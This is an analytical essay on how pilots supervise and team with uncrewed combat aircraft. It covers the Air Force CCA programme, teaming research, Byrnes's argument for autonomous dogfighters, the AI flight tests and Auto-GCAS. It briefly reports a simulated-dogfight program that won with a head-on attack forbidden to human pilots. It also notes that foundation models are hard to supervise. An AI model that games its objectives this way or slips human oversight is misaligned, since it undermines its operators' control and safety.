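The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are the nearest thing to Saber 01's escort. They are uncrewed jets built to fly and fight under the direction of a crewed fighter. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered the first two types into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), they will accompany fighters such as the F-35 and the planned F-47, adding to the pilot's sensors and weapons and taking on risks the pilot would otherwise face. The FQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the FQ-44A that October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*.

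By September the FQ-42A had been named Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that the Air Force had recently completed its first live-fire test with a Fury, firing an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target beyond line of sight. The test covered the whole sequence of a strike but was not designed to measure how many such aircraft a pilot could direct.

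One company may build the aircraft and another supply the software that flies the mission. The Air Force chose six companies that may compete for the software work over six years, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, started first. It plans to name one main supplier for these aircraft by summer 2027. It hopes a government-owned software architecture will let it move programs from one type of aircraft to another. It will pay the full licence fee only for software that gives its crews a useful capability.

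This schedule matters for the span of control because the software largely determines both neglect time and interaction time. A pilot who has learned when one supplier's program needs watching may have to relearn this if the supplier changes. The Air Force is also buying the aircraft before settling on the software, so it cannot yet know from experience how many a pilot will be able to direct.

In June, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of plans for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and Military Times reported a long-term goal of roughly 1,000. In September he promised at least 500 by 2032. He also wants 500 cheaper successors to the Reaper by then, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*. Congress has yet to approve the full 2027 budget, and a stopgap law keeps spending near the previous year's level until 11 December 2026.

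The goal of 1,000 drones assumes two for each F-47 and F-35A in the plan, according to ЦАМТО's *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, a Russian defence news report. This ratio is for buying aircraft and does not limit how many drones a pilot might direct on a given day. Two is well below the seven given by the simple formula, but a fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly. If flying and fighting take half of the pilot's time, only 105 of every 210 seconds remain for the drones. At 30 seconds per drone, that is enough for only three, even if no drone ever has to wait.

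Australia's air force has worked with Boeing on a similar aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which first flew in 2021. In a 2025 trial, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, directed two Ghost Bats in flight and a simulated third against an airborne target. Unlike a fighter pilot, the operator did not also have to fly the Wedgetail. In an American trial later that year, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct a single MQ-20 jet drone over Nevada. Both trials showed that crew members can pass orders to drones from another aircraft. To find out how many drones one pilot can direct, experimenters would have to vary the number and count what the pilot missed while also flying and fighting.

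The Air Force calls its new aircraft semi-autonomous, but its June and September announcements, as Military Times reported them, do not list the orders a fighter pilot can give or the decisions the software must leave to a person. Colonel Brandon Baker, then the director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, had earlier described the general idea in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. He said that people could not keep physically flying Predators and Reapers from ground stations. He wanted to move the pilot from "in the loop" to "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small drones that mostly ran themselves. A human would still decide on air strikes.

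Baker's exception also limits how many drones one person can direct. Suppose that each drone finds something it could attack once every 20 minutes, and that a person needs 3 minutes to examine the pictures and ask nearby troops what they know. Seven drones then create 21 minutes of checking every 20 minutes. More autonomy in flight does not reduce this work, because it comes from the rule that a person decides whether to strike. The person can keep up by checking less carefully while still approving every strike, so rules that require a human decision do not ensure enough time to make it carefully.

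### More reach or thinner attention

The number of aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how much one person can control. Saber 01 sends hundreds of tiny aircraft against one missile site, but its crew has made a single decision about a single target that it had time to locate. The crew can understand what it has ordered without following each warhead. Seven drones over seven villages are much harder to direct, because the operator has to establish who is in each village and what they are doing. Demanding an effect works well for the missile site, but over the villages it leaves the software to settle questions that the operator has never considered.

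A crew can also safely direct more aircraft if the aircraft hold their fire while waiting for the operator, as long as a delay is acceptable. In air combat it often is not, so the crew has to decide before the flight what the drones may do without approval, as in Taylor's scheme for setting the computer's authority task by task.

In Sen's formula, each extra aircraft adds to the equipment in X, but the ways of using it in F depend on the crew's time. A pilot with four Predators can watch four places instead of one. But if two of those places become dangerous together, the pilot may be unable to do for either what a pilot with one aircraft could have done, so neither capability set contains the other. Directing four aircraft is probably better for routine surveillance of four quiet roads. A quarter of a pilot's attention is unlikely to be enough for a convoy that may be full of families, given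 that a full crew and its analysts misjudged the convoy in Uruzgan.

A crew is much better off if it can give aircraft back. Saber 01's operator receives the drones from the battle managers over a data link, and could presumably return some the same way if the work became too much. A Predator pilot whose squadron counts sorties per pilot may not have that choice. An air force short of crews will be tempted to set the number of aircraft per crew by the patrols it wants to fill, and the extra aircraft then extend the headquarters' reach while reducing the crew's.

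## The machine as a teammate

A pilot who directs several drones spends much of the time finding out which one needs help. Under supervisory control, the pilot does this work by watching the machines carry out commands. Advocates of human-machine teaming want the machines to do some of it. In a team, each side can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it, so a drone has to keep track of its pilot too.

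*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named two properties that designers have to build in from the beginning. Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see the need. A good supervisory display could provide both, but later researchers asked for more.

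Suppose a pilot is looking for the crew of an aircraft that crashed in a forest. The pilot flies above the cloud, while a drone with an infrared camera searches below it. The drone can fly by itself, but its software often cannot tell a survivor from a deer.

### Ten requirements for a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts with how people work together. People who coordinate make what the paper calls a Basic Compact, often without saying so. They agree to work toward a shared goal, sometimes at the expense of their own short-term goals, and to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing somebody to hospital may break the usual compact of the road, but can warn other drivers by switching on the emergency lights.

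Partners also need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. In an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. Although the display gave everyone the same information, the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called him or her to make sure.

Klein and colleagues turned these observations into ten challenges for machines. The right-hand column below applies them to the search.

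| Challenge | What the machine must do | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Accept the joint goal, and signal when it cannot do its part | The drone reports that its camera is failing |
| Adequate models | Keep track of the partner's intentions and difficulties | It registers that the pilot has turned away to avoid a storm |
| Predictability | Act as the partner expects, and anticipate the partner | It flies its search lines in the agreed order |
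| Directability | Accept changes to what it does and may do | The pilot forbids it to go below 500 feet |
| Revealing status | Make its state and intentions obvious | It shows which ground it has covered and where it will go next |
| Interpreting signals | Understand the partner's signals | It does not treat the silence of a busy pilot as consent |
| Goal negotiation | Take part in revising goals when things change | Short of fuel, it offers to finish the valley or to stay over a possible survivor |
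| Collaboration | Treat every plan as open to revision | It replans when the pilot adds a riverbank to the search |
| Attention management | Direct attention to what matters | It interrupts for a warm shape, but not for each finished line |
| Cost control | Keep down the effort of coordinating | It combines routine reports into one |

A well-designed tool could meet several of these requirements. The drone can show its route and accept new orders without any information about the pilot. But teaming requires more than supervision does, because the drone also needs some model of the pilot to interpret a silence or judge whether a message is worth an interruption.

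Some of the requirements conflict. Klein and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, which can make the operator reluctant to adapt in return. If the drone learned to stay silent whenever the pilot was busy, this would usually save the pilot's attention, but the pilot could no longer take its silence to mean that it had found nothing.

Managing attention is hard even with one simple fault. As Bainbridge had warned, automation that corrects for ice on one wing can hide the problem until the automation nears its limit. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say such alarms typically come too early or too late because they don't account for the situation.

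In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the compact that people make. They hoped that some machines might eventually be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and with little ability to anticipate. Software that converses in ordinary language has since made it easier for people and machines to exchange messages. This provides only part of what teamwork requires, because a fluent description of what a drone will do is useful only if the drone then does it.

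### The search as a coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer engineers a method for turning such requirements into displays and software. They argue that merely assigning each task to a person or a machine ignores how the two will coordinate, and they want designers to look for the ways each depends on the other.

A dependence is hard when one party cannot do the job without the other, and soft when that party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependences.

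The designer breaks the work into parts and rates how well each party could perform each part and how much the other could help. Johnson and colleagues mark the ratings with four colours. The table uses words instead, and its ratings are invented for the search.

| Part of the search | Drone performs | Pilot's help | Pilot performs | Drone's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly low under the cloud | Reliable | None | Impossible from above | Essential |
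| Notice a warm shape | Misses some | Catches some of these | Misses some when busy | Points out shapes |
| Judge whether it is a survivor | Not good enough | Essential | Usually right | Circles for a better view |
| Decide whether to continue with little fuel | Not good enough | Essential | Reliable | Calculates the time left |

A designer who only compared people with machines would probably give the drone the first two parts and the pilot the last two. The table also shows how each could help the other. Where neither is fully reliable, Johnson and colleagues often support both ways of doing the job, so that one can try if the other fails.

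Each form of help leads to specific requirements. To judge whether a warm shape is a survivor, the pilot has to see the picture and know where it came from. The drone has to prompt the pilot for an answer whenever its software is uncertain, and the pilot has to know what the drone will do if no answer comes. The answer must also change what the drone does. These are requirements for observability, predictability and directability, and an engineer can build and test a feature for each one.

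A new form of help can create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog, who gets help finding the way but now has to control where the dog goes. When the drone circles for a better view, it burns fuel and leaves other ground unsearched, so the pilot needs to be able to see these effects and stop the circling. Because too much information can be as big a problem as too little, Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships they have chosen to support.

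### What happened in a robot contest

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each of the 26 qualifying teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. Each task had five versions, and teams had 30 minutes for each attempt. DARPA imposed a communication delay of at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepted a bandwidth penalty to keep its operator closely involved.

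With a half-second delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put much of its effort into reliable walking software. (A pilot who lands an aircraft over a satellite link faces the same limit.) The operator could easily recognise the hose, and the team wrote no software for that task.

At first the team recorded a successful attempt to grasp the hose and had the robot replay it. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then had the robot replay the recording one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. But if a step failed, the operator still had to abandon the recording and make another. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

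During the five hose runs, the operator used an average of ten recorded sequences per run, half of which needed no intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check progress and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 sequences still failed. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The team had also kept an awkward control for moving each joint separately, and Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without it.

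The team won with 52 points, and the next two scored 39 and 34. This is good evidence that close human involvement can beat a push for autonomy, even over a slow link. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the entries differed in many ways besides their approach to teamwork. Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Their operator also managed only one robot and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. A pilot could hardly stop to check each of four drones nine times in half an hour, so working this closely with one machine reduces the number a person can direct.

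### Control as joint work

In *Human control of AI systems* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo propose teaming as a better basis for control. They discuss foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and many other products.

They identify four weaknesses in supervision. The first two are familiar from aviation. Operators lose situation awareness, and organisations may respond by adding still more automation. Operators also trust the system too much. The third weakness is that a fixed division of tasks can become unsuitable when the surroundings change. The fourth is that designers concentrate on keeping the system working and neglect the case in which it works perfectly but a person should stop it for legal or moral reasons.

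According to Tsamados and colleagues, foundation models make supervision harder in five ways:

- They process more information, and faster, than a person can check.
- They are poor at recognising what they cannot do and saying so.
- Their behaviour varies, so an operator cannot easily tell what would count as abnormal.
- Their complexity makes it hard to design a display that shows what matters without overwhelming the operator.
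- Their autonomy can weaken the operator's sense of causing the outcome, and with it the feeling of responsibility.

These models can also do more than earlier automation, but they require more work from people, who have to write instructions, check the output and try again. This keeps people more involved than giving an occasional command and watching the result.

Tsamados and colleagues use the term "negative control" for stepping in after something has gone wrong. In "positive control", the person contributes continually to what the system does, and control results from their joint work. During the search, a pilot exercises negative control by calling the drone back when it strays. With positive control, the pilot and the drone keep revising the search together, and the pilot knows where the drone is going because he or she helped decide.

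They give four requirements for such a team: a shared understanding of the task, good communication, commitment, and conventions that develop as the partners work together. They define commitment as a partner's ability to lock in an action for a time. If the drone commits to staying above 500 feet while a rescue helicopter passes below, any descent below that height suggests a fault or an attack on its software. Commitment seems the most useful of the four for control, because the pilot can detect a broken commitment without understanding how the software works.

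The weak point of the argument is that the qualities that make a machine hard to supervise also make it a bad teammate. A teammate has to be predictable and reveal its state, and Tsamados and colleagues say that foundation models are often neither predictable nor interpretable. They concede that shared understanding is probably the hardest requirement for these models to meet, which they attribute partly to limited reasoning and planning. That last point is probably the one that has dated most since 2024. Their case against occasional supervision is therefore stronger than their case that teaming will solve its problems. But frequent involvement helps even when the machine stays unpredictable, because a person who has just worked on the plan is better able to notice when it goes wrong.

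They also make supervision look narrower than it is. In Sheridan's account, which they cite, the supervisor plans the task and teaches the machine before monitoring it, and both are positive contributions. Others besides Cummings also defend the levels of automation. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), Kaber and Mica Endsley, another human-factors researcher, argue that such scales show the various ways a team can share control of a given function.

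Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Researchers have mostly studied how well teams perform and have given little attention to control. They cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments, mostly done in laboratories with simulations and games. One test bed imitates a Predator ground station, where a pilot, a navigator and a photographer must cooperate to photograph points on a route. Most such studies are short, so they cannot show how a team's habits develop over months. Realistic trials with large models also need a lot of computing power.

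The field also lacks clear measures of whether a team behaves legally and ethically. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. For some tasks, that level may be so low that an unpredictable system is unsuitable even with human control. Tsamados and colleagues add that supervision could again become the main approach if AI research turned to more predictable and explainable systems.

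### Tools and teammates

Researchers disagree about which machines count as teammates. Tsamados and colleagues reserve the term "human-machine teaming" for machines with considerable autonomy. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses it for machines with low to medium autonomy and calls work with more autonomous machines "human-autonomy teaming". An air force that buys a "teaming" system can therefore infer little from the name about how autonomous the system is.

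Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, raises this objection from inside the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), complaining that people call automation a "team member" without clearly defining its functions. When FAA specialists approve a new aircraft, they may examine hundreds of functions, including how the manufacturer has implemented each one and what it assumes the crew will do, and the word "teammate" does not help them do this. Kaliardos wants regulators and planners to rely on tests of specific functions in specific environments, and to treat automation as a possible means to a goal. He also argues that the basic principles of human-automation interaction have not changed with AI, whereas Tsamados and colleagues think foundation models require a new approach.

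In August 2025, Head (2025) reported in The Air Current that the FAA was about to release its own principles, categories and definitions for approving highly automated aircraft. The agency did not assume that full autonomy was inevitable or that automation was always safer.

Kaliardos's criticism applies much more to loose talk of machines as teammates than to coactive design, which uses a table that lists each function and the people and machines that perform or support it. Once the table is filled in, a designer could drop the word "teammate" without losing any information a regulator needs.

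The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. In *Hitting the Books* he discusses the ten challenges of Klein and colleagues and asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or will leave users misled and disappointed. He thinks human teammates are very different from computers, and he prefers the word "tele-bots" for devices that people control. His framework, which the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab summarises in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a system can combine a high level of human control with a high level of automation. It recommends that designers think of "supertools" and active appliances.

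SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* also quotes the concern that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities when computers have distinctive ones. For example, a drone can keep an exact record of every square metre it has searched, but a designer who models it on a human wingman may give it a friendly voice and forget to display the record.

Klein and colleagues could reply that none of their ten challenges requires a machine to look or sound human. They were aware of the danger, since they describe their challenges as walking a fine line between machines that emulate human capabilities and machines that extend them. Both they and Shneiderman want machines that people can predict and control.

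In practice, a tele-bot and a teammate differ in how much initiative they take. A tele-bot would interrupt only under conditions the pilot had set, whereas a teammate would infer from the pilot's actions whether to interrupt, and might propose a different goal. The tele-bot is the better choice when the pilot can foresee what will matter, because its behaviour is easier to predict. A teammate's initiative is more useful when the pilot is in trouble and has no time to change the settings, but a wrong inference would also do the most harm then.

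Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate over whether machines are tools or teammates "quite sterile" and propose the metaphor of a sidekick. But other practitioners find the question useful. *Human-AI Teaming*, a paper on aviation, describes a workshop with designers of digital assistants in the European research project JARVIS. One of the key questions from the workshop was whether the designers needed teaming at all or should use AI only as a tool.

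### Who answers for the team

The best argument for Shneiderman's side of the dispute concerns responsibility. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, cited in SF Magazine, warns that people who treat human-like robots as teammates may develop false expectations of what the robots are responsible for. They may also become attached to the robots and misuse them.

The Basic Compact depends partly on there being consequences for breaking it. A human partner who abandons a search without warning may lose a job or a reputation, but a drone faces no such loss. Its commitment to stay above 500 feet is a specification, and the people who wrote, tested and approved the software must take responsibility for it.

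Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's point that, under FAA rules, the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, is legally responsible for the flight however much automation is in use. She sees a gap between that responsibility and the authority people give machines. Yet she favours teaming, and argues that engineers should design the roles of person and machine together, although this is harder than designing two independent systems.

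Her position shows that a person and a machine can share the work without sharing the responsibility. Tsamados and colleagues also hold that some decisions need a morally accountable party, which the machine cannot be. But they add that when automation reduces what operators can do, their responsibility should shrink accordingly. The rest must then fall on the people who designed, approved or ordered the system. If the law keeps placing all of it on the pilot, calling the drone a teammate leaves the pilot worse off, because the pilot answers for a partner they only partly control.

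### Whether teaming is the capabilities view

In the capabilities view, Blair and Helms ask whose purposes the combination of person and machine serves, whereas teaming concerns how the two coordinate. Johnson and colleagues deliberately make their model symmetrical, so the machine can help or direct the person as well as the reverse. The capabilities view instead treats the machine as an amplifier of human will, which does not direct anyone. Goal negotiation also gives the machine some part in choosing goals, which Blair and Helms would leave to the crew, although the crew can still make the final choice.

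Two designs for the forest search show how much the ideas can differ. In one, which borrows from the interface in the robot contest, the pilot sees the drone's next search lines, can move, repeat or skip any of them, and can take over the camera. If the pilot suspects that the survivors have walked toward a river, the drone can search there within a minute while its software handles the flying. The pilot has more choices than when working alone or with a drone that only follows a fixed route.

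The other design is based on a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. When the robot was unsure about an obstacle, it sent its operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself. This was a sensible way for one person to help one robot, but a headquarters might have twelve drones searching twelve forests, all sending the pictures they are unsure about to one person, who presses "survivor" or "not a survivor".

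Each drone shows this person what it has detected, requests a response at predictable moments and acts on it. The design therefore provides observability, predictability and directability for the one relationship that the designer chose to support. Yet the person can give only two responses and cannot choose where to search. The person is both part of a human-machine team and a component in the sense that Blair and Helms dislike. The two designs differ in whether the person can change the plan or only answer questions that arise within it.

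A good teammate could serve a pilot better than an amplifier in one respect, by assessing evidence independently of the pilot's expectations. Teaming researchers generally treat common ground as an advantage, and Blair and Helms want ground commanders to share their intent with drone crews. In Uruzgan, however, a ground commander heard his own suspicion repeated from the air and could mistake it for confirmation. Similarly, if a drone's software adjusts to a pilot's hunch that survivors are by the river, it may label more warm shapes there as people, and the pilot may take the extra labels as evidence that the hunch was right. A designer can avoid this by using the pilot's plan to direct the drone's search while keeping the pilot's expectations out of the software that classifies what it finds.

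## Machines that act faster than a pilot can

A drone that shows its pilot a picture and waits for an answer can work well over a forest, where nobody is trying to shoot it down, but a fight with an enemy aircraft leaves much less time to confer. The strongest objection to Blair and Helms rests on this difference. In *Nightfall*, Michael Byrnes (2014), an Air Force captain who flew Predators and Reapers, argues that machines will inevitably outfly human pilots in air combat. Blair and Helms denied that people and machines compete for the same job, but if Byrnes is right, they compete as well as cooperate.

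### Why Byrnes expects the machine to win

Byrnes starts from the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A pilot observes the situation, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts, then begins again because the opponent has moved. A pilot who completes the cycle faster can keep changing the situation before the opponent has responded.

Byrnes treats each step of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) as a task for a processor, and he predicts that machines will do every step better than people can. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds on average to react to a simple stimulus, and he writes that a machine can make millions of corrections in that time.

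Byrnes imagines an uncrewed fighter called FQ-X, which he describes as a computer with an airframe strapped to it. It is small and stealthy and can turn harder than a human body could stand. It closes to gun range and fires an explosive round into a chosen part of the enemy aircraft, such as the front of an engine. Byrnes chooses a gunfight because pilots regard close combat as the most artistic part of their work, so a machine that wins there should manage the simpler parts too. Two rounds cost about $20, against roughly $300,000 for a short-range missile. FQ-X also needs no practice flights to maintain its skills, and if an enemy shoots one down, the others can learn from its last moments.

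Byrnes's best evidence was a 2008 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a former F-15 pilot's software learned to manoeuvre into a firing position without examples of tactics to copy. Byrnes admits that this work was at an early stage. He also calls aiming the gun the hardest design problem after the artificial intelligence (AI) itself. He considers it the greatest risk to the project because engineers would have to redesign the whole aircraft if it proved too difficult.

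Blair and Helms imagined crewed aircraft leading drones into defended airspace. Byrnes complains that they never ask what happens if the enemy sends something like FQ-X against the crewed aircraft in the middle.

The quarter of a second matters less for flying the aircraft than Byrnes suggests. A jet that begins a 9 g turn a quarter of a second early has moved less than three metres off its old path by the time a human opponent starts to turn, and no airframe can follow millions of corrections in that time. The delay matters much more for aiming. In the crossover model, at the same phase margin, a pilot with a total delay of 0.3 seconds can correct errors only a third as fast as a machine with a delay of 0.1 seconds. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest at gun range. At long range, the first side to detect and identify the other has the advantage, and a quarter of a second rarely decides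 which side does so first.

Byrnes also limits his claim to fights between aircraft, so it doesn't cover attacks on ground targets such as the convoy in Uruzgan. He calls the sky an extremely sterile environment compared with the ground, where targets sit among countless other objects and an attack depends heavily on context.

### Where Byrnes keeps a person in charge

Byrnes divides an engagement into five phases, drawn from a study of how wolves hunt: searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill. Each phase would have its own level of autonomy. The machine could fly most of the engagement with its data links off, so that the enemy could not detect its transmissions, and contact its operator when a moral question outweighs the risk of being noticed. Byrnes also suggests letting the machine fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but requiring an operator's consent before it takes a human life.

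When such an aircraft works as intended, he calls it "an extension of the will of the person who commanded it", which is almost Blair and Helms's definition of the capabilities view. When it goes wrong, he fears that nobody will answer for it. He cites the American fighters that shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The system that failed consisted of people, rules and several aircraft, and nobody went to jail.

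Byrnes also supplies evidence for Blair and Helms's complaint about headquarters. In a footnote, he recalls that during the 2011 air campaign over Libya, the air commander repeatedly relayed directions to Predator crews by text chat. Blair and Helms would return the lost discretion to the crew, whereas Byrnes would let the aircraft conduct the fight.

### The exchange in 2015

Byrnes continued the argument in *Dark Horizon* (Air & Space Power Journal, 2015). He distinguishes ordinary combat automation, such as an autopilot that takes over a pilot's task, from "emergent combat automation", in which several automatic systems together produce a tactic that no pilot had. To get emergent combat automation, the pilot would tell an onboard machine pilot what the commander wants and then monitor the machine. This is much like the idea of demanding effects proposed by Blair and Helms, and Byrnes thanks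 Blair as one of his reviewers.

Most of the article is about people. Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators and found three main reasons why crews were leaving: overwork, a service culture that favoured traditional flying, and little power to improve their own circumstances. He did not survey crews of other aircraft for comparison, so we cannot tell from his results how unusual the discontent was. His best example fits Blair and Helms's argument, because it shows leaders defending a pilot's manual task against a tool that a pilot had made to do the job better. Captain Brandon Magnuson found his squadron working out holding patterns on spreadsheets and wrote a program that told the pilot when to turn to release a bomb on time. Some leaders objected that if software made the decisions too simple, the work would no longer be flying.

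Major Michael Kreuzer replied in the same issue with *Nightfall and the Cloud* (Kreuzer, 2015). He points out that both sides expect autonomous aircraft to take over more air combat, but differ mainly over how closely people will work with them. He agrees with Byrnes that the basics of air combat are largely algorithmic, since junior pilots spend much of their training mastering textbook manoeuvres. But like Blair and Helms, he expects people to supervise, from the ground or from another aircraft.

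His technical objection is that a program's choices are limited by assumptions people made before the war, while a human can use information that nobody thought to include. He also doubted that machines would soon truly learn, noting that people have predicted since the 1940s that human-level AI is about a generation away. That doubt is now out of date, because software taught itself to dogfight five years later, but his objection about assumptions still holds.

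Kreuzer expects advanced uncrewed fighters to save some of the cost of crewed ones, but not most of it, because they need many of the same systems. He also expects the best mix of aircraft to change during a war. At the start, enemy aircraft are dangerous and fairly easy to tell from civilians, which favours autonomy. Later, the air is safer and the remaining targets on the ground are harder to identify, which favours remotely piloted aircraft.

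In *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, published in War on the Rocks, the defence analyst Paul Scharre takes a position close to Kreuzer's. He wants "centaur" control, in which machines do whatever can be automated and people keep the decisions that depend on context. His main reason for leaving the pilot on the ground is fatigue. Flying to Taiwan and back would take a fighter pilot based on Guam about 90 per cent of an eight-hour sortie.

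### From simulated dogfights to real jets

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other in one-on-one, guns-only fights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none. The simulator gave the programs the opponent's exact position and motion, which the pilot had to judge by eye. There were no safety pilots because nobody could be hurt. Heron's program exploited the lack of danger by flying straight at its opponent and firing head-on, an attack that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide.

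The score supports Byrnes's view on aiming, but it is poor evidence about the observing half of the OODA loop because the simulator did most of the observing for the machine. The head-on attacks also illustrate Kreuzer's point, since the program had learned to win under assumptions that do not hold for a pilot who wants to survive.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) reports 12 flights in the first half of December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) puts the time taken to move from simulated F-16s to a real one at less than three years.

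In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers began with defensive set-ups, moved to offensive ones and ended with the two jets flying nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. This time the AI had to follow the training rules, and DARPA said it broke none of them, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Defense One (2024) reports that two pilots sat in the X-62A. They could disengage the AI at any time, but Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says they never had to during the dogfights.

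DARPA did not say who won, according to a report in The Verge quoted by Big Medium. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat. The flights are good evidence that it can, but they cannot show whether the machine was the better fighter pilot, so any report of a victory for either side is a guess. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall showed his confidence in the software by riding in the aircraft while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

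Later tests moved toward longer ranges and real sensors. In June 2025, Saab and the AI company Helsing announced that software had flown a Swedish Gripen E fighter against another Gripen beyond visual range. The software signaled when to fire but left the firing to a safety pilot on board.

In April 2026, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. The AI used it to intercept a live T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company, which made both the sensor and the software, describes this as a move away from simulated target data. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) shows a crew of two leaving for one of the flights. The AI had to reach a tactical intercept position, which covers Byrnes's closure phase and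 perhaps his capture phase, but not the kill.

By July 2026, an AI was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot on board can change between human and AI control with one switch (DARPA, 2026). The kit doesn't change the jet's core software, so the Air Force can convert ordinary fighters instead of depending on one special aircraft. But Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform beyond visual range and how much people can trust it.

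Byrnes wrote that the technology might become viable the next year or in 30 years. Twelve years later, machines can fly the manoeuvres and have begun to find their opponents with real sensors. Each of these flight tests had a pilot aboard who could take over, and none included an enemy trying to deceive the machine and shoot it down. The evidence supports Byrnes's case that handling the aircraft will not keep fighter pilots in work. It is much weaker evidence against the capabilities view, which never depended on the pilot being the fastest at the controls.

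### A machine that overrules its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began installing on its F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control of the aircraft without waiting for the pilot's approval. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the path is about to touch the margin, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

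An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and about 210 metres to pull up, the machine has to start recovering roughly 340 metres above flat ground, with no safety margin. A pilot who needs two seconds to hear a warning and respond would have to hear it 250 metres higher. On a low attack run, a pilot in full control may often be below that height and would soon learn to ignore the warning. Because the machine acts itself, it can wait until almost any pilot able to pull up would have done so.

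The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. They ranked collision prevention last because pilots switch off a system that interferes with their flying, and it cannot prevent collisions when it is off.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived toward the ground while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the official count of pilots saved by the system had passed ten. This count is more convincing than most claims for automation, because the pilots in these cases were plainly not going to recover in time.

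Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for a field study published in 2017. The pilots generally trusted the system, though with some healthy scepticism, and its saves had strengthened their trust. They tended to blame its faults on hardware. The interviews are good evidence that pilots accepted the system, but they cannot establish how often it pulled up when the pilot needed no help. The interviews also raised the concern that the display's warning of an approaching pull-up might change how pilots fly, for instance if they came to treat it as a guide to how low they could go.

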